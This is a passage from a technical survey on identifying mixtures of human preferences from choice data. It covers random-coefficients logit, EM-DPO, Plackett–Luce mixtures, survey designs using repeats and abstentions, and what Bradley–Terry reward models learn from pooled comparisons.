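V = Σ w(x)u(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)p(x)

where p(x) is the chance of prize x. Equal weights give expected utility. The exchange in the betweenness example doesn't work here because the two new people don't have weighted utilities. With three prizes, two numbers describe each person, and choices reveal the distribution of every weighted average of the two. That is enough to recover the mixture. With four prizes, each person needs four numbers, and the choices no longer reveal enough combinations of them. Lin constructs two different populations that give the same frequencies on every menu, and the construction extends to any larger number of prizes.

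The failure with four prizes was not easy to foresee. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, had proved uniqueness for three prizes and suggested weighted utility to analysts who wanted an identified alternative to expected utility. Whether the mixture is unique also does not depend simply on how many numbers describe a person. Lin points to a theory of choice under ambiguity in which the mixture is unique even though each person has a set of beliefs that no finite list of numbers can describe.

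The 2020 paper also shows that choices can fit expected utility perfectly even when nobody in the population follows it. In the example, everybody has weighted utilities with unequal weights, and the weights vary so evenly across the population that the departures from expected utility cancel out. An analyst who assumed expected utility would find exactly one mixture of preferences that fits the choices, but nobody in the population would have any of the preferences in it.

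## Fitting mixtures of utility functions

An analyst can learn how people value a lottery's prizes by varying the chances of winning them. Most options aren't lotteries, but analysts can often describe them by features, such as a car's price and fuel economy, or the length and tone of an AI response. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, analysts can similarly learn how people value the features by varying them.

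### The random-coefficients logit

Suppose each option has a list of known features x, and each person has a private list of weights β, one for each feature. A person's utility for an option is β·x, which is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, plus a random term. With the usual assumption about the random terms, the chance that a person with weights β picks option i follows the logit formula:

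P(i | β) = exp(β·xᵢ) / Σ exp(β·xⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options on the menu. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model with β·x as the score.

Weights differ from person to person, and f(β) describes how common each list of weights is. The choice frequency for option i is the average of P(i | β) over the population. Economists have used this model, called the random-coefficients logit or mixed logit, since 1980. The analyst knows the features and the frequencies and wants to recover f.

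*Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) uses academic conferences to show why one set of weights for everybody isn't enough. Suppose 60% of authors work on computer vision and always prefer the vision conference, while the rest split evenly between two similar machine-learning conferences. The vision conference gets 60% of the papers whether it competes with one of the others or with both. But a single logit model that fits the 60–20–20 split predicts 75% for the vision conference against one rival, because 60 is 75% of 80. A mixture of two logits correctly predicts 60% in both cases.

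Mixtures of logits can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. This makes them useful for prediction, but it also means that a good fit is weak evidence that the population contains the particular types in the fitted mixture.

The weights also combine taste with consistency. Someone with a weight of 2 on length may care twice as much about length as someone with a weight of 1, or may care equally and choose more consistently. Recovering f doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

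### Opposite tastes cancel in pairs

Write z for the difference between two options' features. A person with weights β picks the first option with probability σ(β·z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). This curve is symmetric, so σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, which is why opposite lists of weights cancel out in the example from Chidambaram and colleagues. Across the whole population, the share who pick the first option is

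½ + ¼ ∫ [f(β) − f(−β)] tanh(β·z/2) dβ

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The population enters this formula only through f(β) − f(−β). If two populations have the same difference for every β, they produce the same frequencies on every pair, whatever the features.

The table gives four populations choosing among options with a single feature, whose value is 1, 0 or −1.

| Population | 1 chosen over 0 | 1 chosen over −1 | Three-way menu: 1, 0, −1 |
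|---|---|---|---|
| Half β = 2, half β = −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44, 0.12, 0.44 |
| Everyone β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 75% β = 2, 25% β = −2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65, 0.12, 0.23 |
| Half β = 2, half β = 0 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.60, 0.23, 0.17 |

The remaining pair, 0 and −1, has the same difference as 1 and 0, so it gives the same frequency. The last two rows show that the problem also arises when the camps are unequal in size, since pairs can't distinguish a population in which a quarter of people dislike the feature from one in which nobody does. The three-way menu reveals the camps through how often people choose the middle option, because those with strong tastes in either direction rarely pick it.

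The argument also holds for curves other than the logistic, because the same cancellation occurs whenever the random terms are independent and have the same distribution for both options.

But cancellation may be the only obstacle. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) considers populations with finitely many types, where the features vary enough. Pairwise choices then determine the mixture if no type has all-zero weights and no two types have exactly opposite weights. So pairwise choices can be enough in principle if the analyst knows that everyone prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one, other things equal. Two people who both put a positive weight on correctness can't have exactly opposite weights, even if they disagree about everything else.

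Groups with nearly opposite preferences are still hard to detect. If half the population has β = 2 and half has β = −1.9, 50.5% of people pick the option with feature 1 over the one with feature 0. An analyst would need about 34,000 answers to reliably distinguish this from an even split.

### What a third option adds

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices from menus of three or more options determine f under certain conditions. To see why the third option matters, suppose one response has a small amount x of some feature and its rivals have none. With one rival, the share who pick the response is

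½ + E[β]x/4 − E[β³]x³/48 + …

With two rivals, it is

⅓ + 2E[β]x/9 + E[β²]x²/27 + …

E[β] is the average weight in the population and E[β²] is the average squared weight. The formula for pairs contains only odd powers, so the slope at x = 0 gives the average weight, but the curvature there is zero however much people differ. With three options, every power appears, and the curvature gives E[β²], which is 4 if the population is split between β = 2 and β = −2, and 0 if β = 0 for everyone. Higher derivatives give the averages of higher powers of β, and under a mild condition the full set of averages determines f.

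With several features, the analyst can also recover averages of products of weights, such as the weight on length times the weight on formality. These averages show whether the people who want long answers also want formal ones.

The theorem has four conditions, and some of them ask a lot of AI feedback data:

- The menu has at least three options. A record of the favourite is enough, so annotators don't have to rank the others. Standard pairwise comparisons fail this condition.
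- The features vary freely in every direction around zero. Small variations are enough, whereas related proofs needed features that range very widely. But developers would still need responses that differ slightly in length without differing in tone, and the same for every other combination of features. This condition also excludes some simple tastes. To describe someone who likes medium-length answers, the analyst would have to add the square of length as a feature, and length and its square can't vary independently.
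- People's weights are independent of the features they see. Developers can arrange this by assigning prompts and responses at random. It fails if users write their own prompts and, say, programmers both ask different questions and like shorter answers.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the averages to determine f. Formally, if m_k is the average of the k-th power of the size of β, these averages are finite and the sum of m_k^(−1/k) over all k is infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for weights that can't be negative, doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

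The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows every feature that matters, that utility is linear in those features, and that the random terms have the logit form. If people also care about humour and the analyst hasn't measured it, the recovered f may be wrong no matter how much data there is.

Even when all of this holds, f can be hard to estimate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification is "necessarily irregular" for questions such as what share of people have a weight below some value. In practice, the error of any well-behaved estimator shrinks more slowly than in a typical survey, where four times as many answers halve it. Weak preferences make estimation even harder. If the two camps in the table had weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the middle option would get 31% of the three-way choices, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

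### Why this is consistent with Fishburn's example

Fox and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Fishburn's example and McClellon's result about logit models because it concerns different data and makes stronger assumptions.

Fishburn's example has four fixed dishes, whose 17 independent frequencies can't determine a whole distribution of weights. Fox and colleagues assume that the analyst sees choices as the features change continuously, which supplies an unlimited number of frequencies. Linear utility links these choices, because someone who gives up a little formality for a little more length in one menu will accept the same trade in every other, apart from the random terms. Independence means that the same mix of people faces each version of the menu.

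For any four responses, other mixtures of rankings fit as well as the one that f implies. The analyst can reject them only by assuming that the same weights and the same kind of random term apply to all the other responses.

### Sorting annotators into types

Chidambaram and colleagues apply this theory to language models. For three-way choices, they restate Fox and colleagues' theorem in terms of prompts and responses. They also show that two-way choices are enough if each user makes many of them. A user's log-odds of picking one response over another equal β·z, so enough varied comparisons give linear equations that determine β. The number of comparisons must grow with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. The analyst also needs the user's choice probabilities, which a single answer to each question doesn't reveal.

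The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is too strong as a general claim, because pairs can be enough when no two types are opposites. It is accurate when the analyst can't rule out opposites.

For practical use, they propose an algorithm called EM-DPO, which assumes that annotators fall into K types and trains a separate language model for each. It combines DPO with expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting mixtures:

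1. Start with K copies of a language model and a rough initial grouping of the annotators.
2. For each annotator and each type, multiply the type's current share by the probabilities that its copy gives to all of that annotator's choices. Rescale the results so that they add up to one across types. These are the annotator's chances of belonging to each type.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these chances across annotators.
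4. Train each copy with DPO on everyone's choices, giving more weight to annotators who probably belong to its type.
5. Repeat from step 2. The experiments used five rounds.

For example, suppose two types are equally common. The first type's copy gives an annotator's choice a probability of 80%, and the second type's copy gives it 40%. The annotator then has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such choices, the chance is 89%. The algorithm therefore works much better when each annotator's choices are linked. For menus of three or more responses, it uses the logit formula instead of the Bradley–Terry formula. Chidambaram and colleagues then combine the copies into one model, using a rule that limits the largest loss to any type.

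EM-DPO was tested on two datasets with simulated annotators, using the language model Mistral 7B. In the test of three-way choices, each annotator made only one choice, picking whichever of three phrases best matched their personality. The phrases came from a set of 990, each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. Annotators had one of three personalities, defined by the weights they gave these traits. The first had weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), the second had exactly the opposite weights, and the third had weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). When annotators choose between only two phrases, the first two personalities cancel out, and the data look as if 60% of annotators were choosing at random.

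The table shows how often the trained models favoured the phrase an annotator chose. The last column gives averages weighted by group size.

| Method | First (30%) | Second (30%) | Third (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
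| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

Three-way choices improved accuracy for the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the gain was modest. Accuracy rose by 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points for those groups and fell by 1.7 points for the third. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 points but remained 14 points below the result with known personalities.

Even this gain may not have come from better identification. A choice among three phrases carries more information than a choice between two, so it might improve training anyway. A simpler method, which grouped annotators by the wording of the phrases they chose, also did slightly better with three-way choices, by 0.7 to 1.6 points per group. The trait scores also take only three values, so the experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's condition that features vary continuously.

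The other dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains national polling results. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 training annotators from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 questions. For instance, a simulated Mexican annotator supported using the army against drug traffickers with 84% probability. The experiment tested the algorithm with linked choices, but it did not test the case for a third option because every question had only two.

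EM-DPO was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (71.5% against 73.2%) and Mexico (74.7% against 75.4%). The gains were larger on the reward margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. EM-DPO had a higher margin for all four countries than both the single model and models trained with the countries known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have found real divisions within countries. But a model's margins can also grow because it has become more confident, and EM-DPO's accuracy was no better overall than that of the models trained with the countries known.

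The evaluation also gives several copies an advantage over one, because the researchers reported, for each group, the copy with the highest margin on that group's test data. They chose four types for both datasets by checking performance on held-out data, although the personality data contained only three, so the number of types that predicts best is not a reliable count of the types that exist.

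### Types with their own score for every option

Analysts can also fit types without using features, by giving each type its own weight for every option. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Luce model to rankings, a person picks their first-place option with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. In a mixture of these models, members of a type share weights, but chance makes their rankings differ.

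That variation within types makes them harder to recover than a mixture of rankings. If everyone ranks every option, the analyst knows the share of each ranking, but may still be unable to tell which types produced it. Both of these populations give every ranking of three dishes the same frequency:

| Population | Type's share | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
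| 1 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In both populations, 52% of people rank *a* first, 29% rank it second and 19% rank it third, with *b* and *c* equally likely to take either of the other places. But only the first population contains a minority that tends to dislike *a*.

The example comes from a general construction in Zhao, Piech and Xia's *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016). They prove that full rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options can't always determine a mixture of k types. For two types, four options are always enough, and they conjecture that 2k options are enough for k types.

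Most mixtures are easier to recover than these worst cases. With six or more options, full rankings determine almost every mixture of up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, where m is the number of options and the brackets mean rounding down. That allows two types for six options, six for eight, and 24 for ten. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights and shares, so a random draw has zero probability of producing one.

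Zhao and colleagues apply this to an earlier study that found four voting blocs in Irish election data with five alternatives. Four types would need at least eight alternatives, and five is too few even for the more generous result. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well, and Zhao and colleagues argue that such studies should discuss whether their blocs are unique.

*MoPLEx* (2026) raises the same concern about AI training, using Fishburn's example with four responses in place of the four dishes. The two populations rank any three responses with the same frequencies and differ only when they rank all four. Developers who want to find more types may therefore need annotators to rank more responses at a time.

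### Recovering types from choices alone

Annotators often report only a favourite, which reveals less than a ranking. The table gives sufficient conditions for recovering two types, including their weights and shares.

| Data | Does it determine the two types? |
|---|---|
| Pairs, with at least five options | almost always |
| Menus of two and three | always if the types are equally common, otherwise almost always |
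| Menus of two, three and four | always |
| Each person's top three, in order, from four or more options | always |

The last two rows come from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019), which also shows that each person's top two choices plus pairwise comparisons would be enough. Chierichetti and colleagues proved the result for equally common types, and *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) extended it to unequal shares, with rare exceptions.

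One of those exceptions shows how misleading small menus can be. Suppose every option except x has a weight of 1 for everyone. In the first population, two thirds of people give x a weight of 4/9 and one third give it a weight of 64. In the second, two thirds give x a weight of 4 and one third give it zero, so they never pick it. Chierichetti and colleagues show that x gets 53% of choices against one rival and 44% against two in both populations. The figures differ only when x has three rivals, with 40.4% in the first population and 38.1% in the second. With only the smaller menus, an analyst couldn't tell whether x has a devoted minority or appeals to most people and repels the rest.

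The result for pairs is more surprising, because it requires no record of which choices came from the same person. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, settled this long-open question by treating the frequencies as a system of polynomial equations. Five options give ten pairwise frequencies, and so ten equations. Two Bradley–Terry types have nine unknowns (four relative weights for each type, plus the share of people in one type). Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so they used computer algebra to solve the system for one pair of types. The only solutions were the true types and the same types with their labels swapped. They then proved that if this holds at one suitable point, it holds almost everywhere.

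Opposed camps are among the exceptions, and may be the most important one. The 75–25 population in the earlier table and the population in which half of people don't care each have two Bradley–Terry types. Both populations produce the same choice frequencies for every pair, however many options there are. Populations close to these are technically recoverable, but only with very large samples.

The result also depends on knowing that there are exactly two types. Three types over five options have 14 unknowns, more than the ten frequencies can determine. Most feedback on AI responses isn't enough even for two types, because it doesn't include every pair from a set of five responses to the same prompt. A prompt with only one pair of responses adds one frequency but two unknowns, the relative weight of the responses for each type. More prompts of this kind can't reveal the types unless some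 assumption, such as shared features, links people's preferences across prompts.

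## Collecting data that separate the candidates

An analyst can collect different data instead of adding assumptions, and the change can be small. In Fishburn's example, the choice frequencies don't show whether the diners who prefer hot dish a to b are the same ones who prefer salad c to d. The canteen can find out by asking each diner both questions and recording the two answers together.

### Linked choices

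The share of diners who answer a and c is t, the share with the ranking abcd. Answers collected separately are consistent with any value of t between zero and one half. If the canteen asks 400 diners both questions, its estimate of t will usually be within five percentage points of the true value.

Sher and colleagues list panel data, which follow the same people across choices, as one way to recover the full mixture. In 2020, Lin made a similar point about lotteries. If everyone follows expected utility, the frequencies from separate menus already imply how often people make each combination of choices. Under looser theories they may not, but observing the combinations directly can make the recovered mixture unique again. With three prizes and weighted utility, three linked choices between pairs of lotteries are enough, even if the analyst doesn't assume that everyone ranks the prizes in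 the same order.

Two linked answers are not always enough, and it matters which two the survey links. Consider two populations, each with four equal groups:

| Population | Rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | abcd, badc, cdba, dcab |
| 2 | abdc, bacd, cdab, dcba |

These populations produce the same choice frequencies on every menu and the same joint frequencies of answers to any two pairwise questions. For instance, a quarter of each population prefers both a to b and c to d. But among people whose favourite is a, everyone in population 1 prefers c to d, while everyone in population 2 prefers d to c. A survey can therefore tell the populations apart by asking each person to pick a favourite from all four options and then to choose between c and d.

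This design works for any mixture of rankings of four options if the survey varies the second pair from person to person and other respondents choose from the three-option menus. For example, people who pick a from the full menu and prefer c to d must hold abcd, acbd or acdb. The Block–Marschak number q(c, {b,c,d}) is the share of people who rank a first and c second, which is the combined share of acbd and acdb. Subtracting it from the share who pick a and prefer c to d leaves the share of abcd. The same calculation, with the letters changed, gives every other share.

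### Full rankings

An analyst who doesn't want to work out which links are needed can ask each person to rank all the options. People can do this through pairwise choices, with each question depending on their earlier answers. Five questions are always enough to sort four options, and 22 of the 45 possible pairs are always enough to sort ten. Asking about some extra pairs lets the analyst check whether each person's choices are consistent, which pooled data can't show. For example, a person who picks a over b, b over c and c over a has contradicted themselves.

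Lin reports a newer result by Dutta, Masatlioglu and Mu (2026), who prove that a kind of record they call random binary choice paths is enough to determine the whole preference mixture.

Even when the data identify a mixture, no survey will measure the shares of all 3.6 million rankings of ten options. But when each respondent gives a full ranking, the analyst can estimate any particular share or average directly from the sample. For example, the share who prefer both a to b and c to d is then as easy to estimate as the share who prefer a to b.

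### Asking for less than a ranking

A full ranking may also reveal more than the analyst needs or the respondent wants to disclose. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies a planner who sorts the possible rankings into classes and wants to learn only which class a person belongs to. The planner offers the person several menus and sees all the choices. Kumar asks when some set of menus reveals the class and nothing more.

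The canteen can find a person's favourite of three dishes with the single menu {a,b,c}, which doesn't reveal the order of the other two. Finding the least favourite is harder. The rankings abc and acb have different dishes in last place, and only the menu {b,c} separates them, because a person with either ranking picks a whenever it is available. The canteen also needs {a,b} and {a,c} for the same reason. The answers to these three menus reveal the whole ranking, so any set of menus that always identifies the least favourite also reveals the order of the other two.

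This is also why a "best two" shortlist fails. Naming the best two of three dishes, in any order, is the same as naming the worst. In Kumar's version, people also have an outside option, such as buying nothing, and a product is acceptable if they prefer it to that option. The planner wants to learn each person's best k acceptable products, or all of them if there are fewer than k. Suppose k is two and someone finds all three products acceptable. To tell the shortlist {a,b} from {a,c}, the planner must offer a menu with b and c but without a. Someone whose shortlist is {b,c} will then reveal which they like better. The same problem arises whenever k is more than one and less than the number of products.

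Kumar proves that only two shortlists of this general kind avoid it. The planner can ask for the favourite acceptable product, using one menu that contains everything, or for all the acceptable products, using a separate menu for each product that contains only that product and the outside option. The proof assumes that the rule treats all products alike, includes every product the person prefers to one on the list, and lists at least one product if any is acceptable.

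A survey can still ask people directly for their best two, but it is hard to give them a reason to answer truthfully. The planner could reward each person with one of the options, selected using their answer and a random draw. Kumar cites a 2021 proof by Azrieli and colleagues that such rewards can make truthful answers the best choice, whatever the odds of the draw, only for classes that menus can reveal exactly. The rewards can't do this for a best-two question unless it also collects more information.

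The general test uses a map in which each ranking is a point and a line joins every two rankings that differ by swapping two neighbouring options. A menu separates the two ends of a line if it contains both swapped options and nothing ranked above them. Kumar shows that menus can reveal a set of classes exactly when the classes meet two conditions:

- A person's ranking can change into any other in its class through swaps of neighbouring options without leaving the class.
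- The lines between classes follow a consistent pattern. For example, if the classes separate cab from cba, they must also separate abc from bac, because any menu that separates the first two rankings contains a and b but not c.

The first condition rules out asking only whether a diner's two favourites come in the same set meal. Suppose one meal pairs a with c and the other pairs b with d. A diner gets both favourites if they prefer a to b and c to d, or b to a and d to c. The rankings abcd and badc are both in this class, but changing one into the other means reversing two preferences, one at a time. The ranking in between is either bacd or abdc, and both are outside the class. The canteen therefore can't learn whether the diner's favourites go together without also learning which dishes they are.

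When the classes pass the test, Kumar shows how to construct the smallest set of menus that reveals them. Every other set that reveals them contains these menus plus redundant ones, so the smallest set is also the cheapest as long as adding menus never lowers the cost.

Many analysts need menus that reveal the class but won't mind if they reveal more. Kumar describes work by Healy and Leo (2026) on this case. They show that a set of menus is good enough exactly when it separates the two ends of every line between classes. Finding the cheapest such set is then a covering problem, in which each menu covers some of the lines and the set must cover them all. For the set meals, the menus {a,b} and {c,d} are enough.

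### What a ranking leaves out

Even a complete ranking doesn't show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Two diners can both rank the options abc even if one barely distinguishes a from b and the other barely distinguishes b from c. The canteen could ask each of them to choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. The first diner would take b and the second would gamble. Such questions measure the gaps between options on each person's own scale, but they don't make one person's scale comparable with another's.

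Response times, meaning how long people take to answer, are another possible source of evidence. According to *Time will tell* (2018), they can sometimes show which option people prefer without any assumption about the form of the noise in their choices. If the noise is of the kind that logit and probit models assume, response times also let us calculate choice probabilities for pairs nobody has compared.

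*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reward models. Some people answer everything quickly, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

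In experiments with simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model trained on all of it. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the response times, which suggests that it came from the information in them. But simulated response times depend on preference strength by design, so these experiments can't show how well the method would work with real annotators, who also slow down for long or confusing responses.

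For language models, they used agreement among annotators to indicate how strong a preference was. This seems riskier when people differ, because agreement measures strength only if annotators broadly share the same preferences. If two equal camps feel strongly in opposite directions, agreement is as low as when nobody cares. Agreement can also be perfect when the preference is mild, as long as everyone shares it and answers consistently.

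### What an even split can mean

Saravanan and colleagues work out which additional answers can separate waverers, settled camps and people with no preference. For a given comparison, let m be the chance that a person prefers the first response minus the chance that they prefer the second. m is 1 for someone who always prefers the first, −1 for someone who always prefers the second, and 0 for someone who is evenly torn. There is also some probability that a person has no preference or wants to decline. If the survey forces them to answer, they pick either response with equal probability.

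Three numbers then summarise the population:

- μ is the average of m. The first response gets a share (1 + μ)/2 of the choices.
- τ is the variance of m across people. It measures persistent disagreement, meaning differences between people that remain when they answer again.
- α is the average probability of having no preference or wanting to decline.

Three quite different populations split 50–50:

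| Population | μ | τ | α | Two strangers disagree | One person changes answer | People who would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices determine μ and nothing else. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

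0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

These limits hold because a person who has no preference half the time can't have an m above 0.5 or below −0.5. For an even split, the limits allow any τ and α that add up to at most one. The populations in the table are the three corners of this region. A 70–30 split has μ = 0.4, so α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If α is zero, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

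Repeats reveal τ. Score an answer as 1 for the first response and −1 for the second. Two answers differ with probability ½(1 − the average of their product). For two strangers, the average product is μ². For two answers from the same person it is the average of m², which is μ² + τ. Therefore

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

Suppose two strangers disagree 50% of the time, but the same person gives a different answer only 10% of the time when asked again. The gap is 0.4, so τ = 0.8, and most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Under the limits above, α can then be at most 0.2.

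The analyst can find α by counting how many people use an abstain button. Repeats are still needed to distinguish settled camps from waverers, since neither group would use the button. Repeats alone aren't enough, because waverers and people tossing coins change their answers equally often. With both kinds of data, the analyst can determine all three numbers.

Even these numbers don't fully describe the population. For example, two different populations can both have μ = 0, τ = 0.8 and α = 0. In the first, everyone belongs to one of two equal camps and picks their usual favourite about 95% of the time. In the second, 80% of people belong to two equal camps and always pick their favourite, while the other 20% pick each option half the time. Asking each person more times would distinguish the two populations. With four answers per person, 1.5% of people in the first would pick each option twice,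 compared with 7.5% in the second.

A positive τ also doesn't have to mean that people hold opposite views. Suppose 40% of people always prefer the first response and 60% have no preference. If the survey forces an answer, the split is 70–30 and τ is 0.24, although nobody prefers the second response. A developer who saw only the repeats might build separate models for two camps, one of which doesn't exist, a mistake that an abstain button would prevent.

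### How many repeats?

Saravanan and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating τ. With n people who answer twice and N separate single answers, the probability of an error greater than ε is at most

2 exp(−nε²/8) + 2 exp(−Nε²/32)

To estimate τ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, an analyst can set each term of the bound to 0.025. For one comparison, that requires 3,506 people who answer twice and 14,023 single answers. The corresponding bound for α requires only 185 people who are offered an abstain button.

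The figures for τ are very cautious because the bound covers every possible population. In the example with τ = 0.8, about 140 people answering twice would be enough by a standard approximation. That is still far more than most prompts in a preference dataset receive, so Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats for only a small part of the data.

A developer who needs only the average τ across a dataset can collect fewer answers per prompt. Two people compare the responses to each prompt, and one of them does so again later. The developer takes the share of prompts on which the two people disagree, subtracts the share on which the repeated answers differ, and doubles the result. With 2,000 prompts and the disagreement rates in the example, the typical error in the average τ would be about 0.03.

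Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. They simulated three kinds of population with the same pooled frequencies. The right response was to average people's answers in the first, personalise the model in the second, and ask more questions in the third. A rule that used only anonymous answers did little better than guessing at telling the populations apart, while one that also used repeats and abstentions did so reliably. This confirms the algebra, but the simulated people were designed to satisfy the assumptions.

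Real respondents may remember their first answers, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose everyone is evenly torn, but 80% of people recall their first answer and repeat it. Only 10% will change their answers, so the analyst will again calculate τ = 0.8, even though the true value is zero. Waiting longer before the repeat, asking other questions in between and swapping the order of the responses should all help. But if the wait is too long, people's preferences may change, which would make τ look too small.

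People with no preference may also favour one side when a survey forces them to choose. If half the population has no preference and picks the longer response 80% of the time, the longer response will get 65% of the choices even if everyone else is evenly divided. An analyst who doesn't know about this habit can't even recover μ from the forced choices. Randomising the on-screen order removes a bias towards the response on the left, but not a bias towards length.

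An abstain button avoids this problem if people use it only when they have no preference. But some may use it to save effort, and people who abstain may mean different things by it. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would distinguish two of these meanings. Repeating the comparisons with the button available would also show whether the same people keep abstaining.

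### What public datasets record

Public datasets of human feedback on AI responses differ in how much of this information they contain. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset doesn't indicate who made each choice, and it can't be used with any of the methods above that need links, repeats or abstentions.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models, also lets them call a tie or mark both responses as bad. These options record some of the cases that a forced choice would hide, although a tie could mean that the user saw no difference or couldn't decide. The site's 2023 release of 33,000 conversations includes an anonymous number for each user, so an analyst can link votes from the same user.

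PRISM links every conversation to a participant. At the start of a conversation, up to four models respond, and the participant scores each response from 1 to 100. The scores rank the responses and give some indication of how strongly the participant prefers one to another, though people may use the scale differently. Participants also write their own prompts, so two people rarely judge the same responses. To compare their preferences, an analyst has to describe the responses by shared features, which brings back the assumptions of the previous section.

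Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, comes closer to what the methods need. It contains almost 200,000 comparisons, each among four responses, from annotators in five countries. It records which choices came from the same annotator, and many annotators received some of the same prompts. Offering four responses also prevents opposed tastes from canceling out, which is a problem with pairs.

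None of these four datasets was designed to record the same person answering the same question twice. An analyst can use the last three to study how people's choices differ, but can't directly measure how much of the disagreement on a given comparison would remain if the same people answered again.

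## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

For each prompt and pair of responses, pooled comparisons reveal only the share of people who would choose the first response over the second. A reward model replaces these shares with a score for each response. The scores depend on both what people prefer and which comparisons the developer collected.

### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Let p be the true share of people who choose the first response in a pair, and s the share that the scores predict. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that with unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training minimises the average of

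p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted shares. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so training gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones.

An exact fit is possible when the odds multiply. For example, if people choose a over b by two to one and b over c by three to one, they must choose a over c by six to one. The pooled choices of people who disagree usually break this rule, even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. But if a prompt has only two responses, there are no odds to multiply and some pair of scores always fits, so a good fit is not evidence that annotators agree.

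The earlier population of 40% abc, 35% bca and 25% cab breaks the rule badly, because its majorities form a cycle. The table shows the best fit when every pair appears equally often.

| Choice | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 65% | 48% |
| b over c | 75% | 58% |
| c over a | 60% | 43% |

All three predictions are too low by the same 17 points, since no set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. More data would not correct this error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, the scores kept getting closer to those of the best-fitting model as the sample grew from 128 comparisons to 131,072. The average error in the predicted shares fell from 6.9 points to 2.8 when the true shares fitted a Bradley–Terry model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't.

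They also describe a way of building datasets, without any human comparisons, that guarantees a reward model can fit them exactly. The winning response comes from one source, such as a strong language model, and the losing response comes independently from another, such as a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first source produces it than the second does.

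### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Suppose a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool. With enough data, the reward model then ranks the responses by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for comparisons affected by information that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who made the choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives the same result for DPO. A short proof appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

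1. At the best fit, a response's average predicted chance of beating a random response from the pool equals its true average. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit.
2. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, and so a higher average.
3. The order of the scores therefore matches the order of the true averages, which are the Borda scores.

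In the population with the cycle, a beats a random alternative 52.5% of the time, b 55% and c 42.5%. The reward model therefore ranks b first, although 65% of people prefer a to b.

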